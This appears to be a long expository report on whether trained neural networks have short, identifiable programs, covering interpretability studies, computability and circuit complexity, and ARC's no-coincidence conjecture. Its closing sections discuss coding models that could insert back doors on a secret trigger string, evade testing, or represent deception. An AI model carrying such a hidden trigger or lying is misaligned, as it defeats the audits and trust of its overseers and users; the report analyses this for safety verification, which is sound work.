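McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem implies that any number from 0 to 14 can be identified from its remainders on division by 3 and 5. If the remainder is 2 for division by 3 and 3 for division by 5, the number must be 8. One can therefore add modulo 15 by adding modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately.

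This doesn't work for 59, which is prime, but the frequencies allow something similar. On a clock with seven hours, frequency 2 arranges the numbers around the circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. A neuron that responds to the answer 0 will also respond somewhat to 4 and 3, the numbers next to 0. At frequency 3 the order is 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2, so the numbers next to 0 are 5 and 2. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a small group, and only 0 is in both groups.

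McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers, including both clock and pizza transformers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron followed a simple wave, and the networks usually kept their accuracy when the researchers replaced the neurons' values with fitted waves. Deeper layers of transformers also needed a second kind of wave. The researchers also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which remains the same algorithm when programmers implement it with different data structures.

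At this level of description, clock and pizza networks run the same program. But the abstract algorithm doesn't specify how a network combines a and b, which is where the two methods differ, so it can't be used to predict that a pizza network with one circle will fail on opposite numbers. The two versions of Euclid's algorithm in the first section are related in the same way. A coarser description covers more networks but predicts less about each, so a network can have several correct programs that don't contradict each other.

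### Thousands of readings of a tiny network

Different programs at the same level of description can also fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for explanations that pass the field's usual tests.

Méloux and colleagues began with *circuits*, which are parts of a network that still give the right answers when everything else is deleted. Their network had 85 circuits that made no errors. For each one, they tried to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The two-neuron XOR network from the first section shows how one neuron can have two readings. Its neuron a holds the number of ones in the input, which is 0, 1 or 2. If we count 1 and 2 as "on", the neuron computes OR, but if we count only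 2 as "on", it computes AND. In that network only OR works, because the other neuron already computes AND and the output needs both. A network with more neurons than it needs can have more readings that work. They found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two programs for XOR and looking for places in the network where each program's steps might happen. To test a place, they changed the neurons' values there and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network were running the program. Both programs passed perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

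As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts somewhat overstate the problem, because they count the same program again when it appears at a different place in the network. More importantly, the circuit test shows only that part of the network could do the task alone, not that the whole network relies on that part. The random layer of Hänni and colleagues, from which one can read off half a million ANDs, would pass similar tests. A program that the network implements should also account for the parts deleted in the test, and Méloux and colleagues suggest a requirement of this kind as one possible remedy. They doubt that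 choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because two quite different explanations may differ in length by a single neuron.

Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer possible interpretations, at least up to four gates, so some of the ambiguity seems to come from spare capacity. Large language models may have less spare capacity, but nobody can count all their circuits to check.

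Méloux and colleagues also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrange's or Hamilton's equations and get the same predictions. Several explanations of a network may likewise work equally well if the only goal is to predict or control it.

### Any program, if the map is free

In larger networks, a program's variable is usually spread over many neurons, so researchers rewrite the activations in new coordinates before testing whether the network contains the variable, much as MIPS did for small recurrent networks. They then run the network on two inputs, copy the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable from the second run into the first, convert back to ordinary activations and let the network finish. If the network does contain the variable, its output should match what the program would produce after the same swap.

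Suppose a model has to complete "Anna and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to". The right answer is "Anna". A proposed program has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other person. If we replace the variable's value with the one from a sentence in which the giver was named first, the model should answer "Ben".

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible change of coordinates is allowed, a network that solves a task passes the swap test for every program that solves the same task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, that every layer can still lead to every output, and that the network has room for the program's steps in the right order. Roughly speaking, the change of coordinates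 can then act as a lookup table that identifies the input from the activations, supplies the value the program's variable should have, and, after a swap, picks activations that lead to the required output. This means the change of coordinates runs the program, with very little contribution from the network.

The same thing happened in experiments. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps for language models from the Pythia family on sentences like the one about the mango. The maps got perfect scores even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. But on a simpler task, the score for one of the three programs they tried never got far above 50%, apparently because the map was too small.

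The usual way to block such matches is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation can mix neurons together, but it can't store a table of inputs and answers. When Sutter and colleagues used only linear maps, the match was close to perfect only in a fully trained model, and during training it rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. This looks like how a good test would behave, but they say they cannot justify that impression formally, and a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. A linear map would also miss features stored nonlinearly, and there is growing evidence that networks store some features that way.

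A map can also be tested on inputs unlike its training data. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used new names, as one would expect if it had memorized the names from training.

A third safeguard is to measure description length by counting the bits in the map as well as those in the program. A program with one variable is very short, but if connecting it to the network takes a second neural network with eight layers, the program and map together are not a short description. Researchers who train small classifiers on activations have proposed similar measures, but Sutter and colleagues note that this work never settled how to weigh accuracy against complexity.

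### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers had a similar dispute long before. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, runs every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock never returns to exactly the same physical condition, so we can divide its history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven different one-minute stages. If we call the odd-numbered stages "A" and the even-numbered ones "B", the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

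Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam has matched only a single run. A program also determines what would happen in other circumstances, including from states that this run never reaches. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition that Putnam's labels don't cover.

Chalmers then shows that this reply is not quite enough. Suppose the rock contains a "clock", a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a "dial", a part that stays wherever one sets it. We can use one dial setting for the actual run and others for the states that the run leaves out. The labels then also correctly describe what would have happened from those states, so the rock runs every automaton that takes no input.

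Chalmers therefore also requires the object to have separate physical parts that correspond to the separate parts of the program, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains. Not everyone accepts that this settles the matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends the weaker claim that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the states of any given program run. Schweizer and Jablonski (2013), in *Abstract Procedures and the Physical World*, conclude that running a program is never a property of the object itself and always depends on how an observer describes it. Shagrir points to cases in which one system implements several automata at once.

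The flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues are closer to the rock with a clock and a dial than to Putnam's original rock, because they also correctly predict what would happen after a swap. If Chalmers's condition required the separate parts to be separate neurons, it would exclude these maps, but it would also exclude correct descriptions of networks in superposition, in which many features share the same neurons. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, maps restricted to separate neurons generally gave the worst match, even for trained networks. Linear maps are a compromise between these restricted maps and the flexible ones.

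The encyclopedia describes two other proposals that carry over to networks. Millhouse prefers the mapping that needs the shortest program to turn the physical description into the computational one, which is much the same as counting the bits in the map. Anderson and Piccinini instead require that we can learn no more about the rest of the computation from a physical state than from the program's state. A rock warming in the sun fails this test because we can work out how many steps have passed from its temperature, but not from the program state "A".

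### Do two networks run the same program?

It may be easier to find out whether two networks share a program than to say what the program is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two descriptions as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can examine every such network, so the researchers create a sample by changing parts of a network that don't affect how it performs the task. These variants should still run the same program. The researchers measure how well a linear map converts the activations of one network into those of another. If the second network resembles the first about as closely as the first network's own variants do, the two probably share a program. The score ranges from 0, when the method can always distinguish the two networks, to 1, when it can't.

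To test the method, the researchers wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. The researchers made 100 networks for each program. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high for similarity, while the score averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and only 0.01 between a sorting program and a counting program. The method therefore also detects partial similarity. The clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition could be called related in the same way.

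The researchers then applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. Earlier studies had found that the two families solve this task with different circuits. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and the researchers can't say why.

If the method holds up, one could study a small model and apply the results to a larger one. But the method depends on knowing beforehand which parts of each network matter for the task, and it compares programs only at a chosen level of description. The researchers argue that choosing a level is unavoidable, because a definition of equivalence that ignores it leads to absurd results.

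### Which features are the real ones?

Researchers often describe a network's program in terms of features, so it matters whether there is one correct list of them. The hypothesis that a network simulates a larger, simpler one depends on such a list existing. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same activations. If they all found the network's true features, a larger autoencoder should find everything a smaller one found, plus any features the smaller one missed.

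Some directions in the larger dictionaries added information that the smaller ones had missed. Others merely replaced directions in the smaller dictionary that did a similar job. Leask and colleagues then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary, to see whether they could be broken down further. The direction for "Einstein", for example, was roughly a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A large dictionary therefore contains features that aren't basic. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size that suits the task, or looking for the basic units by other means.

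One reply is that the method may be at fault. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use as few directions as possible at a time, so it favors one direction for Einstein over three, whatever the network itself does. Another reply is to accept several levels and fit them together. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, and each has to reconstruct the activations without the larger ones. The small dictionaries then tend to hold general features, and the larger ones add specific ones. This makes the lists of features more orderly, but somebody still has to choose the number of levels.

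### Approximate rules and real patterns

Most of the short programs in this report fit their networks only approximately. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky argues that we should expect this of neural networks. In his view, the exact laws of a network describe the activity of its many small units, and rules that use familiar concepts only approximate those laws. He compares this to how Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

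Smolensky's example is a network that answers questions about a simple electric circuit, such as whether the current rises or falls when a resistance increases. If the question makes sense and the network has enough time, it answers as if it were applying Ohm's law. If the question contradicts itself or the network has too little time, it still answers, but the law no longer predicts its answer. On this view, the network itself is the only exact program, and a short program is correct within a certain range.

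The finer account is more useful only for some purposes, though. The formula that Nanda and colleagues give for their network misses 5% of the variance, which is needed to predict the network's exact scores but adds little to an explanation of how it does addition.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposes that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them bit by bit. The description may contain errors. Two people may see different patterns in the same data, each with its own error rate, and Dennett thinks both can be right, with neither description taking priority.

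Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, so a list of its answers takes 1,000 bits. Program A takes 50 bits and gets 50 of the answers wrong. Program B takes 300 bits and gets 10 wrong. Correcting an error takes about 10 bits, enough to identify which of the 1,000 answers to change.

| | Program alone | With all errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 bits | 550 bits |
| B | 300 bits | 400 bits |

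B gives the shorter description if every answer has to be right, but A's is much shorter if we can accept errors in 5% of the answers. Both are real patterns by Dennett's standard, and nothing else about the 1,000 answers makes one of them the network's true program.

Some programs still fit a network better than others. If the data include the network's activations and its responses to interventions as well as its answers, the clock formula fits a pizza network much worse than the pizza formula does. Dennett's standard also rules out the program in Putnam's rock example. No rule about the rock's physical condition determines when it is labeled "A" or "B", so a description has to list the conditions that go with each label. That list is about as long as the record of the rock's history that it was supposed to shorten.

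## Could it be shown that a network has no simpler program?

Anyone who finds a short program for a network can publish it, and others can compare its outputs with the network's. A failed search proves much less. The solver that Alex ran on the Jane Street network stopped at 20,000 variables, even though the network computes MD5, and the unexplained AlgZoo network may also have a simple program that nobody has found. To prove that a network has no simpler program, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Mathematicians have such proofs for logic circuits and strings of bits only in special cases.

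### Most functions are complicated

A Boolean circuit consists of logic gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost all functions from n bits to one bit need about 2ⁿ/n gates. *Separating Circuits* (2021) sets out his proof, which shows that there are far fewer small circuits than functions.

When n = 20, a function's table lists an output for each of the 2²⁰ inputs, so it has 1,048,576 bits. A circuit with 49,000 gates, slightly fewer than 2²⁰/20, can be described in fewer bits. Choosing one of 16 operations for a gate takes 4 bits, and choosing its two inputs takes about 15.6 bits each, or 35 bits in all. The order in which we list the gates doesn't matter, which saves about 14 bits per gate. At 21 bits per gate, the circuit takes about 1,030,000 bits, some 18,000 fewer than the table. Circuits of this size can therefore compute fewer than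 one in 2¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ of the functions. *Separating Circuits* also gives a construction from 1958 that computes any function with only slightly more than 2ⁿ/n gates, so a typical function needs almost as many gates as any function can.

The proof doesn't identify any particular complicated function, and it doesn't apply to trained networks. A typical function of 1,000 bits needs about 10²⁹⁸ gates. A language model with 8 billion weights would use fewer than 10¹⁶ on an input that short, even at a million gates per weight. Any network that people can run therefore computes a very untypical function, and we can't tell from Shannon's count how much further that function's program could be shortened.

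### Why no program can measure Kolmogorov complexity

A circuit always finishes, but a program may run forever. This makes it impossible to write a program that calculates the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose someone had written one, and it was a million bits long. We could then build it into a slightly longer program that does the following:

1. Go through all strings of bits in order of length.
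2. Calculate the complexity of each.
3. Print the first string with a complexity above two million bits, and stop.

Some strings can only be printed by programs longer than two million bits, because there are more strings than programs up to that length. But our program is only a little over a million bits long, and it prints a string that supposedly needs more than two million. This is a contradiction, so the complexity calculator can't exist.

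We can still find upper limits on the length of the shortest program. If we run all programs side by side, giving each a few more steps in every round, the shortest program for our string will eventually print it. But we won't know that it is the shortest, because some even shorter programs will still be running, and there can be no general method for determining whether one of them will print the string later or never stop.

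In the early 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that there is a fixed limit to how complex a formal theory can prove any particular string to be. A string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and a formal theory is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check every proof. Suppose a program goes through all possible proofs until it finds one that some particular string has a complexity above L bits, then prints that string. As an invented example, let the axioms, the proof checker and the search take up 100,000 bits, and let L be 101,000, which takes 17 more bits to write down. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 100,017 bits would print a string that supposedly needs more than 101,000. So if the theory proves only true statements, it contains no such proof for any string.

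Yet nearly all strings of 14 kilobytes or more are that complex. Even if a language model's weights fill 16 gigabytes, this theory could not rule out a 13-kilobyte program that prints them. Adding axioms raises the limit only by roughly the length of the new axioms.

Knowing where the data came from can help where proof is impossible. Fewer than one string in 2⁹⁹ can be shortened by 100 bits or more. If someone had chosen the million birthdays from an earlier section by tossing coins, we could be practically certain that no program shortens the list much. This is a probability based on the coin tosses, not a proof about the list, so it doesn't contradict Chaitin. But experimenters usually use a software generator that starts from a short seed. The generator and its seed are then a short program for the list, though someone who studies only the network that learned the list may have no practical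 way of finding that program.

### With a time limit, the search ends but takes too long

If we accept only programs that finish within a fixed time, we can in principle try them all. For circuits, the corresponding task is the *minimum circuit size problem*, which is to decide, given a function's complete table and a number s, whether a circuit with at most s gates computes the function.

*On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) explains that a proposed circuit is easy to check by running it on every row of the truth table. Finding a small enough circuit, or showing that none exists, seems to require brute force, according to *MCSP Tutorial*. The table for a function of 10 bits has only 1,024 rows, but there are up to about 10¹⁷³ circuits with 50 gates.

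Problems whose yes answers can be checked quickly form the class NP, and the hardest of them are called NP-complete. Jackman (2026), in *XOR-SE in PTIME*, lists it as an open question whether minimum circuit size is NP-complete. Either way, there is good reason to think it has no fast solution. Kabanets and Cai (2000), in *Circuit minimization problem*, showed that a fast solution would have a number of surprising consequences. One is that there would be no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to run backwards and which much of cryptography depends on. One-way functions are enough to build the random-looking functions with short programs mentioned earlier. A fast method for finding the minimum circuit size would distinguish those from truly random functions, whose tables almost certainly need huge circuits.

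If cryptography is sound, then, a network could compute a function with a short program that no fast search can detect.

Kabanets and Cai also argued that a proof of NP-completeness would require strong circuit lower bounds (proofs that a function needs many gates), which seemed beyond existing techniques. In *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, Ilango offers what he considers the strongest evidence so far that the problem is NP-complete. In *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2025) list several variants already proved hard. In one, the table specifies outputs for only some inputs, much as we might care only about what a network does with natural text. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) showed that related problems, including one about learning functions from examples, are NP-hard under two assumptions from cryptography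 and proof theory. All these results concern the hardest cases, so a particular network may still be easy to shorten.

Networks are harder to check than circuits in one respect, because nobody can write out the complete table of outputs for a 1,000-bit input, which would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. Someone who finds a short program can usually compare it with the network only on a sample of inputs, unless they can prove from the weights that the two agree.

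### Functions with a known minimum

XOR is one function for which mathematicians know the exact size of the smallest circuit. The XOR of n bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If we allow AND, OR and NOT gates but don't count the NOTs, the smallest circuit has 3(n − 1) gates, or 57 for 20 bits. A circuit of this size is easy to build, because (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y) computes the XOR of two bits with three gates, and chaining 19 copies gives the XOR of 20 bits.

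Claus-Peter Schnorr proved in 1974 that no circuit with fewer than 3(n − 1) gates can compute the XOR of n bits if XOR itself is not allowed as a gate. Fixing one input at 0 or 1 always lets us remove at least three gates and leaves a circuit that computes the XOR of the remaining inputs or its opposite. Repeating this step accounts for all 3(n − 1) gates. In *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds*, Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2026) turned the proof into an algorithm that takes any smaller circuit and quickly finds an input on which it gives the wrong answer. Carmosino and colleagues also showed in a 2025 paper that all of the smallest circuits are trees of two-bit XOR blocks. But if we allow XOR as a gate, 20 bits need only 19 gates instead of 57, so even this complete result holds only for one description language.

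For other functions the same technique, called gate elimination, has given much weaker results. According to Carmosino and colleagues' 2026 paper, the best lower bounds for specific functions are about 5 gates per input with AND, OR and NOT, and 3.1 if all two-input gates are allowed. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) lists a newer proof that raises the second figure to about 4. That paper's own bound is for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Most researchers expect 3-SAT to need more gates than any polynomial in the input length, but the proven minimum is only about 2.4 gates per bit of input.

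Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, build on a manuscript by OpenAI and give a lower bound on circuit size that grows slightly faster than the input, in proportion to m√(log m) for m input bits. The bound is a theoretical advance if the proof holds up, but the factor √(log₂ m) is only about 4.5 for a million bits. The function it applies to takes exponential time to compute, even with instant answers to NP problems, so it is nothing like what a practical network computes. For a network that reads 1,000 bits and answers yes or no, existing general methods could hardly prove that more than a few thousand gates are needed, even if the true minimum were in the billions.

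Stronger proofs are possible when the language is restricted. For some functions, mathematicians can prove that a circuit with a fixed number of layers needs a number of gates that grows faster than any polynomial in the input size. An exhaustive search is feasible for very small programs. Massalin's Superoptimizer tried programs in order of length, so when it found a four-instruction sign function, that was evidence that no shorter program would work in that instruction set.

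### A wall built from the stones that were lying around

Stephen Wolfram, who has studied simple programs with complicated behaviour for decades, thinks that trained networks generally have no mechanism for us to discover. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he argues that training picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results. He compares a trained system to a wall built from stones lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those stones were available.

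Wolfram's main concept is *computational irreducibility*. A process is irreducible if the quickest way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. He thinks training typically selects such processes, and that nobody can explain in general terms why they work.

He bases this on experiments with simplified networks. One is a grid of black and white cells in which each row depends on the previous one, as in the cellular automata described earlier. At every position the grid uses one of two rules, and this choice corresponds to a weight. In one task, a pattern that starts from a single black cell has to die out after exactly 50 steps. Wolfram's program repeatedly switched the rule at a random position and kept the change unless it made the result worse. It easily found patterns that lasted 50 steps, but most of the resulting grids showed no recognisable plan. Wolfram could design a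 simple solution by hand, using the second rule at one well-chosen position, but the random changes normally didn't find it.

He also built grids from AND and XOR that compute functions of three bits. These grids are small enough that a solver can find the smallest one that works, or prove that no grid of a given size works. The smallest grids had no obvious structure. A grid built from a formula was readable but considerably larger. So even if we found the shortest program for a network and proved that it was the shortest, it might be just as hard to understand as the network.

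### Does the comparison hold?

Wolfram's evidence that there is no mechanism is mostly that the grids look complicated. The weights of Nanda and colleagues' addition network also look complicated until one breaks them down into waves. Wolfram doesn't report searching for a similarly better description of his grids. He writes that one can expect them to be irreducible, but he doesn't prove it. A proof would need a lower bound on the number of steps, which is hard to get for the same reasons as a lower bound on gates.

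An irreducible program can be short. Eight bits specify rule 30, yet the networks in an earlier experiment learned nothing from its output. The composer Michael Gogins argues in *Metamathematics of Algorithmic Composition* (2023) that we can understand an irreducible program perfectly without being able to predict its output. He considers trained language models worse, because he thinks we will probably never understand even part of how they work. That already looks too pessimistic, given what researchers have learned about how models add.

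The most important difference is between the tasks. Making a pattern die after 50 steps requires only one number to come out right. If one grid in a thousand does this by chance, a success carries about 10 bits of surprise, and a search through thousands of grids accounts for all of them, so chance is a complete explanation. The addition network, however, gave the right answer for nearly all of the roughly 8,900 pairs it had never seen. If each answer had a 1 in 113 chance of being right, this would carry about 61,000 bits of surprise, and training did not select for correct answers on those pairs. Luck can't explain this result, but the mechanism that Nanda and colleagues found does.

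The training methods also differ. Wolfram made random changes and used nothing like the weight decay that removed the memorised answers from the addition network. He also tried making the single most helpful change at each step. For a lifetime task, starting from a uniform grid, this produced a very orderly solution, so at least some of the disorder came from the random search. But when the grid had to learn a numerical function, the same method almost always got stuck.

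Wolfram's description fits some networks trained by gradient descent, such as the disorderly skull network, where an orderly solution existed but training didn't produce it. He also expects every irreducible system to contain "pockets" of simpler behaviour, and the addition network could be one. His account may therefore be right about parts of a large model, but it is least convincing for abilities that extend far beyond the training data.

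### Does every striking coincidence have a reason?

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) starts from nearly the opposite intuition, the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, we would expect an explanation to exist, even if nobody could find a proof. ARC regards a trained network's low loss as a coincidence of this kind, because a network with random weights would do far worse.

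To make the idea precise, ARC considers reversible circuits, in which every gate can also run backwards. A circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Still, some circuits have the property for an obvious reason, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns final zeros into final ones.

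ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit together with a piece of advice and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice makes the checker accept. The length of the advice is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice serves as an explanation, but it need not be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. The expected number of hits is then about one instead of 2ⁿ, so the circuit has property P with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. The checker should accept "the first n bits never change" as a reason, even though many circuits of this type lack the property. Replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. Few researchers believe this equality, which would give short proofs for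 "no" answers as well as "yes" answers.

ARC had to discard two earlier versions. In the first, the coincidence was that a circuit always outputs 1. But many kinds of random circuit do this anyway, and a checker could do well without any advice by trying a few inputs. In the second, the coincidence was that a circuit with 2n inputs and n outputs never outputs all zeros. This made sampling less useful, but the version still relied on ordinary random circuits, which don't behave like random functions.

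If ARC is right, a network can have an explanation without having a simpler program. The advice may be as long as the circuit or longer, although ARC suspects that it never has to be much longer. People don't have to understand it either, because ARC wants software to use it, for instance to estimate the risk of rare failures. If a network's only explanation is long and unreadable, Wolfram would be right that there is no story to tell about the network, but wrong that it merely happens to work.

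### Objections and later work

The conjecture guarantees only that the advice exists, and finding it could take as long as finding the smallest circuit. The formal statement also covers just one property of one type of circuit, so proving it would not establish that trained networks have explanations. The conjecture may also never be proved. ARC thinks that, if true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because one can't rule out that some circuit has property P purely by chance.

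*refuting NCP* predicts that the principle holds for roughly compressible systems, for "dumb reasons", but not in general. If so, explanations might exist mainly for systems that also have a shorter description, and ARC's position would add little to the idea of hidden simplicity.

Others have objected that mathematics is full of arbitrary facts, such as a cellular automaton that happens to stop after exactly 100 steps. Hilton replies that the principle allows for these. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true for no reason. Only a large excess would need explaining. By this standard, Wolfram's grids that last exactly 50 steps are not evidence against ARC's view. Hilton says ARC would give up the conjecture if random reversible circuits had property P fairly often, because P would then no longer be an outrageous coincidence.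 He considers this very unlikely.

A follow-up post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* (2025), describes a way to raise the 99% step by step, but the method needs an extra assumption about translating hard problems into one another. A commenter on the post questions whether there is any reason to expect that assumption to hold.

ARC has since centred its work on a more testable idea, the Matching Sampling Principle, which it credits in a later overview with producing many concrete technical problems. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes the goal of this work as the one from the AlgZoo challenge, to do at least as well as sampling. Researchers can try this on one network at a time, without first settling whether every coincidence has a reason.

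## What does this mean for complete reverse engineering?

Some researchers want a complete account of what a network computes because they hope it would let them rule out a certain harmful behavior. Testing alone can't do this. If a coding model writes a million programs and none contains a back door (a hidden way into a computer system), the next one still might. It is less clear whether a complete account would have to be a short program, or whether a long one would be useful.

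### Listing every part

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) gives "a model will never lie" as an example of a claim safety researchers would like to make. This claim covers the worst case on unfamiliar inputs, while machine learning usually deals with average results on familiar ones. Olah tentatively suggests listing all of a network's features. Nobody can go through every possible input, but a complete list of features would in some sense cover everything the network can do.

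Researchers call this plan *enumerative safety*. "Toy Models of Superposition" proposed it in 2022. In the simplest version, someone reads the whole list of features and finds none for deception. The paper considers this unlikely, because a model that knows about the world has to represent bad behaviour too. For example, it can hardly follow a detective story without representing lies. The paper suggests a narrower claim, that the features for deception take no part in certain circuits.

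Complete reverse engineering requires a network to consist of definite parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a related assumption, that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. But *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that enumerative safety depends on a strong version of the idea that networks are made of features, and argues that such versions are probably false. If part of the computation doesn't consist of features, even a perfect list of features will leave it out.

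Someone also has to be able to make the list and know when it is finished, but sparse autoencoders of different sizes produce different lists. Whatever the list leaves out has to be harmless too, and we can't assume it is, because sparse autoencoders' reconstruction error affects how well a model performs.

The unexplained part of a network could also be tiny and still be dangerous. Suppose a coding model inserts a back door only when its instructions contain one particular string of 20 characters. With 95 possible characters, the string takes about 131 bits to specify. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters contain 64 billion bits at 8 bits each. An account that covered 99.9999% of those bits would leave out 64,000, enough to specify nearly 500 such strings. The share of a network that researchers have explained is therefore weak evidence of whether it is safe.

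None of these premises requires a short program. Olah compares a network's features to the entries in a large database, which people can understand, even if it is very long, because it is well organised. He hopes many features belong to families. For example, some language models seem to have neurons for "token X in language Y". A single rule, a list of 20,000 tokens and a list of 50 languages would describe a million such features. This description is shorter, but it still has to include both lists. The clearest examples of families come from image networks, and Olah expects superposition to hide similar ones in language models.

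### What would count as complete?

Suppose a company wants to claim that its coding model never inserts a back door. If researchers had found a short program that the model implements, they could try to prove the claim for every possible input. The program would have to match the model far more closely than the 90% required of the RASP programs, because the model could be inserting back doors only in the cases where the two differ. Even a perfect match might not be enough to prove the claim, just as knowing that the Jane Street network computed MD5 did not reveal the input that solved the puzzle.

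If the model's description consists of a program and a huge table, researchers could prove once that the program is safe, but they would have to check the table entry by entry. An arbitrary trigger phrase would belong in the table. Checking the table would be manageable if each entry could be judged separately, as most facts about balloons can. The company could then say that the program never inserts a back door and that no table entry makes it do so.

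A long description without such a clear division would be harder to check. Suppose it lists 10 million features and a reviewer needs one minute for each. Checking them all would take about 83 years of full-time work, so a team of 100 could finish in less than a year. But 10 million features form about 50 trillion pairs, and features that look innocent separately could combine to form a back door. The reviewers would need a good argument that most combinations don't matter, or software that searches them. Olah thinks AI systems may have to do some of this work, but worries about whether we could trust them to audit other AI systems. The company could say that it had searched for certain kinds of mechanism and found none. This is a weaker claim than "never", though the company could repeat the search whenever someone thought of a new danger.

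ARC's mechanistic estimates would support a claim about how often something happens, such as "fewer than one program in a million contains a back door". Ordinary testing can support such a claim too. After three million independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. An estimate from the weights would be most useful for failures too rare to show up in tests, and nobody would have to understand the explanation behind it. But a failure rate applies only to a particular mix of inputs, and someone who knows a phrase that triggers the failure can cause it every time.

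### Is the goal out of reach?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the whole project is a mistake. They say AI models are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, they add, while an explanation that fits into a person's short-term memory would take up less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If such an explanation existed, they say, it might be possible to make the model itself far smaller and more efficient.

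A terabyte-sized model is a billion times larger than a kilobyte-sized paragraph, so it is hard to see how a paragraph could explain the whole model. But nobody has to hold an entire explanation in memory at once, just as nobody has to memorize all the code of an operating system. A short explanation also might not give us an efficient model, because some short programs, such as an exhaustive search in chess, take far too long to run.

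Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more convincingly that researchers who reduce a model to its main features lose the unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Those cases are often the dangerous ones, which is a serious problem for anyone basing a safety claim on a program that is only approximately right.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, researchers found a group of components that seemed to perform a certain task, but the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns across many neurons instead. Researchers can use these patterns to make models more honest, for example, without tracing individual mechanisms.

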